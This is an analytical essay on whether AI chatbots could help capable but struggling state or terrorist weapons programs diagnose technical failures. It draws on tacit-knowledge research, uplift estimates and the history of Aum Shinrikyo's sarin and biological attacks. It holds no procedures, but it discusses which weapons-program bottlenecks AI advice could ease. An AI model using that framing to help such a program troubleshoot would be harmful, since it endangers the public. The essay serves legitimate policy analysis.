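# AI as a troubleshooting aid for capable but struggling weapons programs

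## What is the claim, and how does it differ from the usual worry about novices?

"Weapons of mass destruction" usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and experts tend to discuss them together with the long-range missiles that can carry them. International treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to confine nuclear weapons to five states. Some governments have run secret programs anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the US State Department has voiced concern about possible biological weapons capabilities in North Korea, Iran, Russia and China (CNAS 2024). Terrorist groups have also pursued these weapons, but their attacks have been rare and have killed far fewer people than such weapons could.

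Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have raised a new worry. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it scientific, and unlike a library, they can answer follow-up questions. Most public concern is about novices, people with at most a basic technical education and no practical experience of the work. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quotes that line among the reasons the debate has become urgent, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* repeats the phrase.

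A smaller group of analysts thinks the greater danger lies with people who are well past the novice stage. They have in mind a moderately resourced program, meaning a state or terrorist effort with funds, premises and some trained staff, but without the depth of a leading power's weapons complex. Its staff can understand the scientific literature, but their work keeps failing and none of them knows why. These analysts fear that AI could explain the failures to them.

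That claim bundles three others, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. Capable programs have often failed for want of practical know-how, even when they had money, equipment and published information.
2. AI can supply some of that know-how.
3. AI's help to such programs adds more risk than its help to novices.

The history of past programs provides evidence about the know-how claim, but a reader can accept that history without accepting the claims about AI or novices. Experiments with AI and trained users can help show whether AI can supply the know-how. The comparison with novices is much harder to test because it depends on how many people or programs would try, how likely each would be to succeed, and how much harm a success would do.

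### A bakery that moves

Suppose a bakery with thirty staff moves to another city. It keeps its recipes and buys better ovens, but the bread comes out flat. The recipes are explicit knowledge, which people can write down, but they don't help because they were written for the old kitchen. The head baker, who stayed behind, would have felt that something was wrong with the dough. That ability is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or by working with others, and which written instructions leave out.

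Troubleshooting means finding out why a technical procedure failed and what to change. The bakers list everything that differs between the two sites, guess which difference matters, change it, and bake again. A chatbot could add possible causes to the list or rank them better, but someone still has to bake the loaves and judge the result.

Uplift is how much better a person or team does with AI than they would with other available means, usually the internet. Suppose half the loaves are fit to sell after the move, and with a chatbot's advice the share reaches 90% within a month. If a search engine and a call to the oven manufacturer would have brought the share to 80% anyway, the uplift is 10 points, not 40. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise requires any measure of uplift to include an explicit comparison with similar users who rely on conventional sources.

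The term "uplift" is used in different ways, which can mislead. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, uses "uplift" for AI's help to less skilled actors and "raising the ceiling" for its help to skilled ones. A broader sense of "uplift" that covers both is more useful for judging this claim, because the argument is about which of the two gains matters more.

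The last term is the binding constraint, the obstacle that limits a program at a given time, so that relieving any other changes little. If the bakery's flour arrives late every week, or the owner sacks anyone who reports a bad batch, even a perfect diagnosis of the dough will barely increase sales. The binding constraint can also change. Once the bread rises, the slow packing line may become the limit. So AI troubleshooting makes a large difference to a weapons program only if the program is limited by know-how rather than by its leadership, secrecy or suppliers.

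Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how the Soviet Union developed an anthrax weapon at one institute and sent the protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. The staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and fitting the process to the new site took a further three years of experiments. The Soviet program had these difficulties even though it was one of the largest in the world and was transferring its own process between its own facilities. The case is good evidence that documents are not enough, but it also shows that a program can eventually succeed by sending people.

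### Who might try, and what they would have to do

In a January 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorted potential attackers into five classes: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) separates lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. The table combines the two schemes and divides states by their resources.

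| Actor | Starting point | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Little education in the field, no practice, few resources | Faster access to information, with explanation |
| Trained individual | Deep skill in one speciality | Speed, troubleshooting, a bridge into neighbouring fields |
| Organised group | Several people, money, premises, uneven skills | Advice that the group can turn into action by pooling skills |
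| Moderately resourced state program | Budget, buildings, trained staff, gaps in experience | Diagnosis of repeated failures |
| Leading state program | Experienced teams, own data, a mature weapons complex | A small relative gain on a very high base |

Moulange's example of a trained individual is Bruce Ivins, the US Army anthrax specialist whom American investigators blamed for the 2001 letter attacks, though the case never went to trial. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an organised group. Iraq and Libya ran moderately resourced state programs, and the Soviet Union ran a leading one. The claim concerns states like Iraq and Libya, and any group with similar resources.

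Building and using a weapon involves roughly four stages: acquisition, production, scale-up and delivery. Bajema and Zarka's list starts with research and puts weaponisation before delivery, and they stress that an actor must master every stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that most assessments of new technology look only at the earliest stage. Her complaint matters more for programs than for novices. A novice will probably never leave the first stage, so a study of early tasks captures most of what AI could do for them. A state program may pass the early stages and then stall for years at a later one, where each step calls for different skills and the steps have to fit together.

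### The rival view, and who holds which

The case for worrying about novices rests on how many of them there are. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. He estimated that if future AI could coach users both in the laboratory and in planning an attack, the number of individuals able to engineer a virus would grow from about 89,000 to 981,000, with wide margins on both figures. People with a bachelor's degree add far more to this growth than specialists do, even though their capable share rises by less, because there are so many more of them. Righetti assumed that the capable share of some 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates in biology would double from 20% to 40%, which adds about 30,000 people. Among 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, he assumed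 a rise from 1% to 11%, which adds two million. Neither addition excludes people the authorities would stop.

However, the model cannot be used to decide between the two views, because Righetti explicitly excluded state programs and called for a separate analysis of them. Its large increase is also an unmeasured assumption about AI systems that cross certain thresholds.

Others focus on individuals and small groups because they think states have less interest in using biological weapons. CNAS judged in 2024 that these weapons are so unwieldy and imprecise that states were unlikely to mount large attacks with them in the near term, whereas terrorists and apocalyptic groups had a record of trying. States can also be deterred, at least in principle. Brent and McKelvey give a technical reason in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). They dispute that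 tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work for a bomb. If they are right, a determined individual needs less practice than the experts suppose, and there is much less reason to treat struggling programs as a special case.

Moulange thinks the field has concentrated on the wrong attackers because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects, and because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, built its thresholds around novices. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson make a similar complaint in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026). They write that the focus on individuals "leaves state-based and terrorist group threats dangerously under-examined", a passage Al Mauroni quotes with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Their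 statement is weaker than the claim, because a threat can be under-examined without being the larger one.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has both worries. Its February 2026 risk report links known chemical and biological weapons to individuals and small groups, whom AI might "raise" to the level of experts, and links novel weapons to moderately well-resourced programs. The struggling programs in this claim fall between these two categories, since programs such as those of Iraq, Libya and Aum Shinrikyo were mostly trying to make things that others had already made.

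Wiblin suggested an S-shaped curve to explain why actors in the middle of the range should gain most from AI. The curve plots the chance of success against expertise. It is flat near zero for people who would fail however much coaching they had, steep in the middle, and flat again at the top for those who can already do the job. If AI adds a fixed amount of expertise, it moves everyone the same distance to the right, and the chance of success rises most for actors on the steep part. In a made-up example using the standard curve of this shape, P(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with AI adding one unit of x, an actor at x = −4 goes from about 2% to 5%, one at −0.5 from 38% to 62%, and one at 3 from 95% to 98%.

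The curve proves less than it seems to. The weakest actor's chance of success rises by only three percentage points, but that more than doubles it, and there are far more novices than weapons programs. Who gains most also depends on the difficulty of the task. Wiblin pointed out that on the hardest projects perhaps only a state like Russia would be close enough to benefit, while on the simplest attacks novices might gain most. AI also may not help everyone equally, since a user who cannot tell good advice from bad may get nothing out of it.

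Moulange's evidence also doesn't match the claim closely, because it comes mainly from people with doctorates working on set tasks. A state program with quarrelling departments and frightened managers may employ plenty of such people and still fail. The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted over the year to September 2025 expected the largest gains to go to states that already had strong expertise and could build custom AI on their own data. They grouped less capable states with non-state actors, as users who would mostly get quicker access to basic information. On that view, more capable programs gain more, and struggling ones don't benefit especially. AI models have improved a great deal since, so this judgement is dated, but it differs from Moulange's about where on the scale AI helps. Chan and colleagues add that a state's gain may be small relative to what it can already do and still matter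 more in absolute terms, because of the state's staff and facilities. In the published 80,000 Hours interview, Moulange himself worries about AI helping "even the Russian Federation".

The first two parts of the claim are in tension. A chatbot cannot pass on know-how that cannot be put into words or pictures, so a program that lacks only that kind stays stuck. But if all the missing know-how can be put into words or pictures, a novice can get it too, and the program is no longer a special case. The claim therefore needs know-how that AI can convey only to people who already have working equipment, hands-on skill and enough judgement to test its advice. Troubleshooting is a good candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, says that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes closest among scholars to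 accepting the history while rejecting the rest of the claim. Even she allows that AI may help experts diagnose problems in biological experiments, though they would still have to do the experiments.

### Why the kind of weapon matters

The claim is most plausible for biological programs. Much of the equipment and training is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, so a state can often obtain it under cover of medicine or farming. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and skill in handling them matters a great deal.

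Chemical programs depend more on industrial facilities, controlled ingredients and keeping workers alive. Bajema and Zarka note that established methods for many older agents already work, so AI has less to improve, though hands-on skill still matters.

The main obstacle for a nuclear program is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes vast and conspicuous facilities to make. Anthropic gives this as its reason for concentrating on chemical and biological weapons, where knowledge can speed up work much more. That reasoning is broadly right, but it applies less well to a state that has already bought the machinery for making nuclear material. The state still has to get the machinery to run, and at that point a lack of know-how may well become the main obstacle.

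Missile programs have to make engines, airframes and guidance work together, and they learn largely from test flights, many of which other countries can watch. Much of the work is finding out why a flight failed, so the idea of AI as a troubleshooter applies to them. Advice alone will do little for a program that lacks suitable materials or somewhere to test. The literature on AI and weapons covers missiles much less than biological weapons.

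## What is tacit knowledge, and how much of it can be put into words?

AI troubleshooting can help struggling programs more than novices only if some know-how can be put into words but is useful only to experienced people. Whether such know-how exists depends on why written instructions leave tacit knowledge out. Some of it cannot be written down, while the rest could be but nobody has bothered. Opponents in arguments about AI and weapons often have different kinds of tacit knowledge in mind.

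The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most riders cannot explain how they stay upright, and nobody teaches a child to ride from a list of instructions. Polanyi thought that science also depends on such know-how. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, summarises his view as saying that scientists rely on traditions, learned practices and background assumptions as well as explicit methods.

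His remark leaves open why we cannot tell. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. An AI adviser that works through text and images might well supply what people have merely left unsaid, but is much less likely to supply what no one can put into words.

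### The laser that would not fire

The classic study of the problem is *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), in which the British sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five in North America.

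Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one. Even then, their copies often failed at first, and they called and visited again. How many visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had.

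These professional physicists had money, equipment and a published design, so their position was more like a moderately resourced program's than a novice's. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up without finding out why.

Some of the causes were very simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that physicists working from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the component close. The laboratory that had designed the electrodes passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail,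 and both lasers worked. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Each of these facts can be stated in a sentence, so the most famous study of tacit knowledge is largely about things that people could have said but didn't. Rivalry was part of the reason, and one scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The scientists with working lasers also didn't understand them well enough to know what a visitor needed to hear.

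A chatbot trained on everything in print in 1971 would not have found a warning about the wire, because the articles didn't give one. But a good physicist who heard about the fault might still have suspected the wire from general principles, and a good model might have suggested it too. Some of the help also came by telephone. A telephone call carries only words, but the caller can describe the apparatus and answer questions about it, which no article allows. A chatbot allows the same exchange, though it doesn't have a working laser in the next room.

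Collins did not rule out success from written sources. He mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university team had decided to follow it, and began by telephoning its authors.

### What people learn when they visit

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later and harder case, in which physicists tried to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set ringing. The usual measure of this is called Q. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, while nobody outside Moscow had got beyond about 50 million. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow team still failed. They spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left with them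 before he checked his notebooks and found that it was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, after another week with him in the laboratory, they passed 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

Besides passing on skill, the visits convinced the Glasgow team that the Russian results were genuine, which kept them going through months of failure. A program trying to make a weapon that others have already made knows from the start that a solution exists, and only has to find its own mistake.

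Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists when they meet:

- **Concealed knowledge** consists of tricks that people keep to themselves or that journals have no room for.
- **Mismatched salience** means that the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- **Ostensive knowledge** requires someone to point, demonstrate or let the learner feel.
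- **Unrecognised knowledge** is a habit that matters to the result without anyone being aware of it.
- **Uncognised knowledge** is an ability, such as speaking one's native language correctly, that people use with no idea how they do it.

An AI adviser looks most useful for mismatched salience, because it can ask questions and a user can send it a photograph without knowing which part matters. A photograph of the failed lasers would have shown the component sitting on the bench. Images also help with some ostensive knowledge, since a user can ask whether a result looks right, but they can't convey how something feels. The adviser can't supply concealed knowledge unless somebody has disclosed it or the model can work it out. It is no better placed to supply unrecognised knowledge than the expert, who doesn't know there is anything to mention.

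Collins's example of uncognised knowledge is the ability to form grammatical sentences. Language models have since learned to do this from examples, without anyone giving them a full set of rules. A machine can evidently acquire an ability that nobody can explain, but it may be unable to pass that ability on to a person, who would still have to practise.

Collins thought that the tacit part of a technique shrinks as scientists understand more of what they are doing, train more colleagues, and build equipment to do the delicate steps. An old technique may therefore need much less personal contact than it did when it was new.

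### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

Know-how that exists only in people can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued on these grounds that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article about their research. If the present designers died without training successors, the physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

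Their evidence comes from the first nuclear weapons programs. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort, expected that designing the bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material, but the design laboratory at Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet physicists who set out to copy it were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design.

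These comparisons don't isolate the effect of know-how. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Britain had first-hand experience as well as information, since several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, but it was still slow. Experienced people seem to need the right industry and organisation around them to make much use of their know-how.

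Both countries eventually succeeded. The history supports the view that missing know-how delays a determined state by years, but it doesn't show that missing know-how can stop one. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. So the question is how much AI could shorten the delay.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at an earlier kind of computer assistance. American weapons designers were using programs of up to a million lines, and they insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgement. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the country. The designers' testimony is weak evidence about present AI, because it is 30 years old and because a simulation program calculates what its user asks it to, whereas a language model can suggest what to ask. More recent work still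 uses the idea of uninvention. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole weapons complex, and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of that.

### Unwritten, bodily and shared know-how

Collins came to think that tacit knowledge is not always personal. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) treats a collective kind as important. In a review, Taber (2013) describes this kind as located in society, with individuals feeding on it like parasites. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson drew on Collins's classification to study weapons programs. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) sets out the version that biosecurity researchers now use, which separates weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge.

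**Weak tacit knowledge** could be written down, but people are unable or unwilling to do it, or find it impractical. The short wire in the laser is an example. Revill and Jefferson (2014) concluded that information technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge, but warned that analysts who neglect the subject get a distorted picture of the threat. AI will probably erode more of it, because it can combine hints from many documents and apply them to the user's problem.

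There is some evidence that language models can also put into words what experts can't. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how tutors respond to children's mistakes in mathematics. They showed a language model real mistakes with replies from novice and expert tutors, and had it write out the steps that an expert follows. They then gave different kinds of guidance to people who had never tutored mathematics, with 85 to 99 people in each group. Those who used steps the model had drawn from the experts' replies came closer to the experts' scores than those who used steps based on interviews with expert tutors.

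This result is striking, but tutoring by text suits a language model unusually well. The expert's reply is written, so the model sees everything the expert did, whereas notes on a laboratory procedure omit most of what the experimenter did. The method also depends on examples of experts at work, and a program that is struggling because it has no such experts can give a model little except records of its own failures.

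**Somatic tacit knowledge** is physical skill that people learn by trial and error or from a teacher. Learners can use text and images to find out what to practise and what a good result looks like. That may shorten the practice, but it doesn't replace it. This limits a novice more than a state program, which can hire people who already have the skill.

**Communal tacit knowledge** develops when experts from different disciplines work together. It is narrower than the collective knowledge that Collins located in society. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has probably absorbed some of what a whole society takes for granted, but it can't learn how a particular team divides its work, or whose measurements the others have learned to double-check, unless someone on the team tells it.

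### Know-how in persons, teams and organisations

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes three "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge, each with knowledge that the others lack. Individuals build up skills over years, some of them unconscious, and pass them on by working beside someone for a long time. Teams create knowledge that no member possesses in full, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations have their own habits of reasoning and ways of arranging work, which can help people learn from each other or prevent it.

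She took the idea partly from research on businesses, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The book also treats documents as reservoirs of knowledge, but incomplete ones, because scientists adapt protocols to their own laboratories and rarely record the changes. A model trained on those documents has the same gaps.

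AI could take over part of a team's memory if the staff recorded their work in it, and it could explain one specialist's results to another. The organisational reservoir is much harder to replace, because a chatbot cannot give two departments permission to talk or make it safe for a scientist to report a failed test. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge even further. A program that hides its work from most of its own staff will probably also limit what they may tell an AI. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, would reduce the danger of leaks to foreigners but not the leaders' fear of leaks between departments.

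The reviewers admired her book but found a weakness that bears on AI. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, objected that it never states when a program counts as having succeeded. He also wondered how the Soviet program had achieved anything if its organisation was as bad for knowledge as she claims. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, had hoped for a table comparing all the cases on each factor, as a first step towards finding which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient. Without such a comparison, a historian can list everything that was wrong with a failed program but can't tell which fault was the binding constraint, or how much further the program would have got with better technical advice.

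### Is the barrier a myth?

Brent and McKelvey think experts take far too much comfort from tacit knowledge, which they define as know-how for a technical project that people can't easily articulate. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* points out that, on this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey break technical work into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI could describe each one.

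Brent and McKelvey rely on two kinds of precedent. The first is people without formal training who complete complex projects, such as the Norwegian bomb-maker. He learned largely from the internet and kept notes that were partly a laboratory diary and partly a manual for others. The notes show that following instructions was not enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. The second is the scientific effort to document how researchers construct viruses, which they take as proof that text can convey such work. From these cases they derive a list of "elements of success", and they conclude from conversations with three models released in 2024 that AI can already put these elements into words.

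The Norwegian case shows that one man could do without a teacher. It is weak evidence of how many others could, because people who try the same thing and fail seldom leave a manual. He may still have needed tacit knowledge and acquired it through practice and repeated failure. He also worked with chemicals, while much of the argument for a tacit barrier concerns living organisms, which vary more. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his work was more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses, but more complex work can still be more predictable.

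The conversations with AI models have a similar limitation. They can show that a model gives accurate advice, but not that a user could carry it out. Brent and McKelvey also criticize existing tests for overlooking AI's help to people who are already skilled. That criticism doesn't depend on their view of tacit knowledge, and it may even be stronger if that view is wrong, since skilled people would then be best able to use the advice.

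Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article rejects this way of treating tacit knowledge. She accepts that scientists working side by side can put some of it into words, but denies that they can put all of it into words. In her view, AI advice is explicit knowledge and has the same defects as a written protocol. It doesn't give users laboratory skills, and they must adapt it to their own equipment, supplies and staff. Even experts must test it in the laboratory.

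Her point about testing is right, but the objection about form is weaker. Collins's physicists got useful help over the telephone, and that help was also put into words. Much depends on whether a chatbot is more like a journal article or a colleague on the phone. The need for tests also doesn't settle how much AI helps, because good advice reduces the number of tests.

Suppose a laser will not fire, there are 20 equally likely causes, and each takes a week to check. A team that checks them in random order will need 10.5 weeks on average to find the real one. Now suppose an adviser names five of these causes, and the list includes the real one 80% of the time. If the team checks those five first, it will find the cause after three weeks on average when the list is right and after 13 when it is wrong. The overall average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5 weeks, less than half the time needed without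 the adviser.

If the list is right only 25% of the time, it is no better than chance. At 10% it is worse than chance, and the average rises to 12 weeks. A skilled team has an advantage because it can cross off foolish suggestions before wasting a week on each. The calculation assumes that there is only one fault and that tests give clear answers. A program with several faults, or with staff who falsify results, would gain less.

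### Which skills take years?

The most recent contribution to the dispute is *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It separates skills that the word "tacit" lumps together, ranking laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. The table gives the paper's estimates and adds a judgement about what an AI adviser could in principle contribute.

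| Skill | Time to learn | What text and images could add |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manual technique | Days with supervision, weeks without | Demonstration and correction, but not the practice |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Explanations and reminders |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | A great deal, since the remedies are in print |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Suggestions for the team to test |
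| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years | Possible causes, reached by reasoning |

The times come from the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not from an experiment. Jia and colleagues support the figures for basic skills by citing how many people have those skills. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition to engineer living cells.

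Jefferson and colleagues had used the same competition to argue the opposite, noting that iGEM teams get considerable guidance from senior academics and that students with a biology background do most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time. A researcher who observed two teams in 2009 saw experiments fail repeatedly, partly because standard biological components that worked in one laboratory did not reliably work in another.

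The two readings can be reconciled, since students can pick up basic technique within weeks and still spend months on experiments that don't work. The competition and the number of degrees both show that basic skills are common, which is enough for a state that wants to recruit staff. They are poor evidence of how quickly a novice would learn alone, however, because competition teams and degree students have teachers.

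Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks basic skills are a serious obstacle for untrained people, even with AI. But Jia and colleagues think relying on that obstacle for security is a mistake, and Brent and McKelvey would go further.

On troubleshooting, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio are much closer. Jia and colleagues call expert judgement a legitimate barrier for novices, who often need years of practice and access to mentors to develop it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would agree, and she accepts that AI may help experts diagnose faults. Brent and McKelvey have less reason to think that diagnosis needs years of training, because the Norwegian they describe solved his own problems without a mentor, but they too expect AI to help skilled people. None of these writers gives a reason to think that AI would be useless to a trained team whose experiments keep failing.

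They disagree more about whether an attacker needs to be good at troubleshooting at all. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If that is so, a program stuck on a hard problem could choose an easier one, and AI's help with difficult diagnosis would matter less than its help to beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the later stages would still demand other skills. This argument is strongest for a program that wants a dependable military weapon, since a terrorist group might settle for much less.

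Jia and colleagues use "novel" for failures that no documentation covers. But a struggling program that is copying someone else's weapon will also meet many failures that are new to its own staff but familiar to specialists elsewhere. Some of the answers will be in the open literature on peaceful work, where a model may find them faster than the staff would. Others may exist only in the memories of people who worked in secret programs, and a model could reach those only by working them out itself.

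## Why did Aum Shinrikyo fall short despite its money and scientists?

Aum Shinrikyo comes up in many arguments about AI and terrorism because it had what terrorists usually lack: money, land, trained scientists and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Yet as far as anyone knows, its biological weapons never hurt anyone outside the cult. Its chemical weapons killed about 20 people. Some analysts attribute this record to missing know-how, and others to bad management.

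Much of what outsiders know about the programs comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study based on interviews and letters from former leaders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the team, which published a revised edition and a Japanese version, *オウム真理教*, in 2012. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the authorities allowed no recordings, and only two team members spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, refused to talk to them. The others had a motive to say that they had only followed orders, although the team found most of them candid.

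### From a yoga school to the Tokyo subway

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, later called himself Shoko Asahara and taught that the world was about to end. The cult had 1,300 members in mid-1987, about 4,000 by the end of 1989 and some 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Those who became monks or nuns gave it everything they owned. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* cites a US Senate estimate that the cult's resources exceeded a billion dollars in 1995, though other estimates start at $300 million. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* estimates that it spent only about $10 million of this on biological weapons over six years.

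The violence started within the cult. In 1988 a follower died by accident, and the leaders hid his death. The next year they killed the follower's friend, who wanted to leave, and then Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 all 25 of the cult's candidates for parliament lost, and Asahara got 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He decided that ordinary people were not worth saving, and ordered his closest followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by bacteria.

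That year members sprayed their product from trucks near parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and a rival sect's headquarters. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Asahara had told his followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a seminar on a distant island. About a thousand people attended, and many of them took vows.

In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons facility on it. The leaders expected a raid and took their weapons facilities apart. The biological program later turned to anthrax, which members released in Tokyo in 1993, again without any known human casualties. Another attempt with botulinum toxin that year also failed.

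The chemical program did better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, learned to make the nerve agent sarin mainly by reading scientific papers. The cult first tried to use it on the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival Buddhist movement. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges in a case that involved it. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but seven people nearby died, and an eighth died later.

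By March 1995 the leaders expected a police raid at any moment. On 20 March they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500. The attack could have been far worse, but the cult had destroyed purer sarin months earlier for fear of discovery and had to prepare a new batch in a hurry. The police arrested Asahara and most of his circle, and Japan executed 13 of the leaders in 2018 (Lee, *Deadly Plot*, 2026).

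### Why the biological program failed

Aum couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, so it gave the job to Endo, the nearest match among followers it trusted. He had studied at an agricultural and veterinary university and done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University. But the cult's weapons were based on bacteria, and Danzig and colleagues think his knowledge of those was mostly theoretical. A physicist handled toxin production under him.

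Endo's high rank protected the biological program when it failed. He owed that rank largely to his religious standing and his talent for raising money. He came up with the idea that converts should consume physical traces of their guru, and the cult later charged them thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood.

Aum would have found it hard to gain the relevant experience in the time it had. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that skill with one organism does not carry over to another, so a program that changes agents starts learning again almost from scratch. Aum changed agents when it moved to anthrax. She also describes a Soviet institute that recruited excellent virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Aum's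 whole effort lasted about five years, with long interruptions and no teachers.

Poor feedback made it even harder to learn from mistakes. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but didn't fall ill. Others accidentally breathed in the anthrax material and were fine. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, tested the toxin on mice and thought the result was ambiguous, because some died but he saw no clear effect. When the attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. Both could have been right, since the cult's homemade sprayers often broke down.

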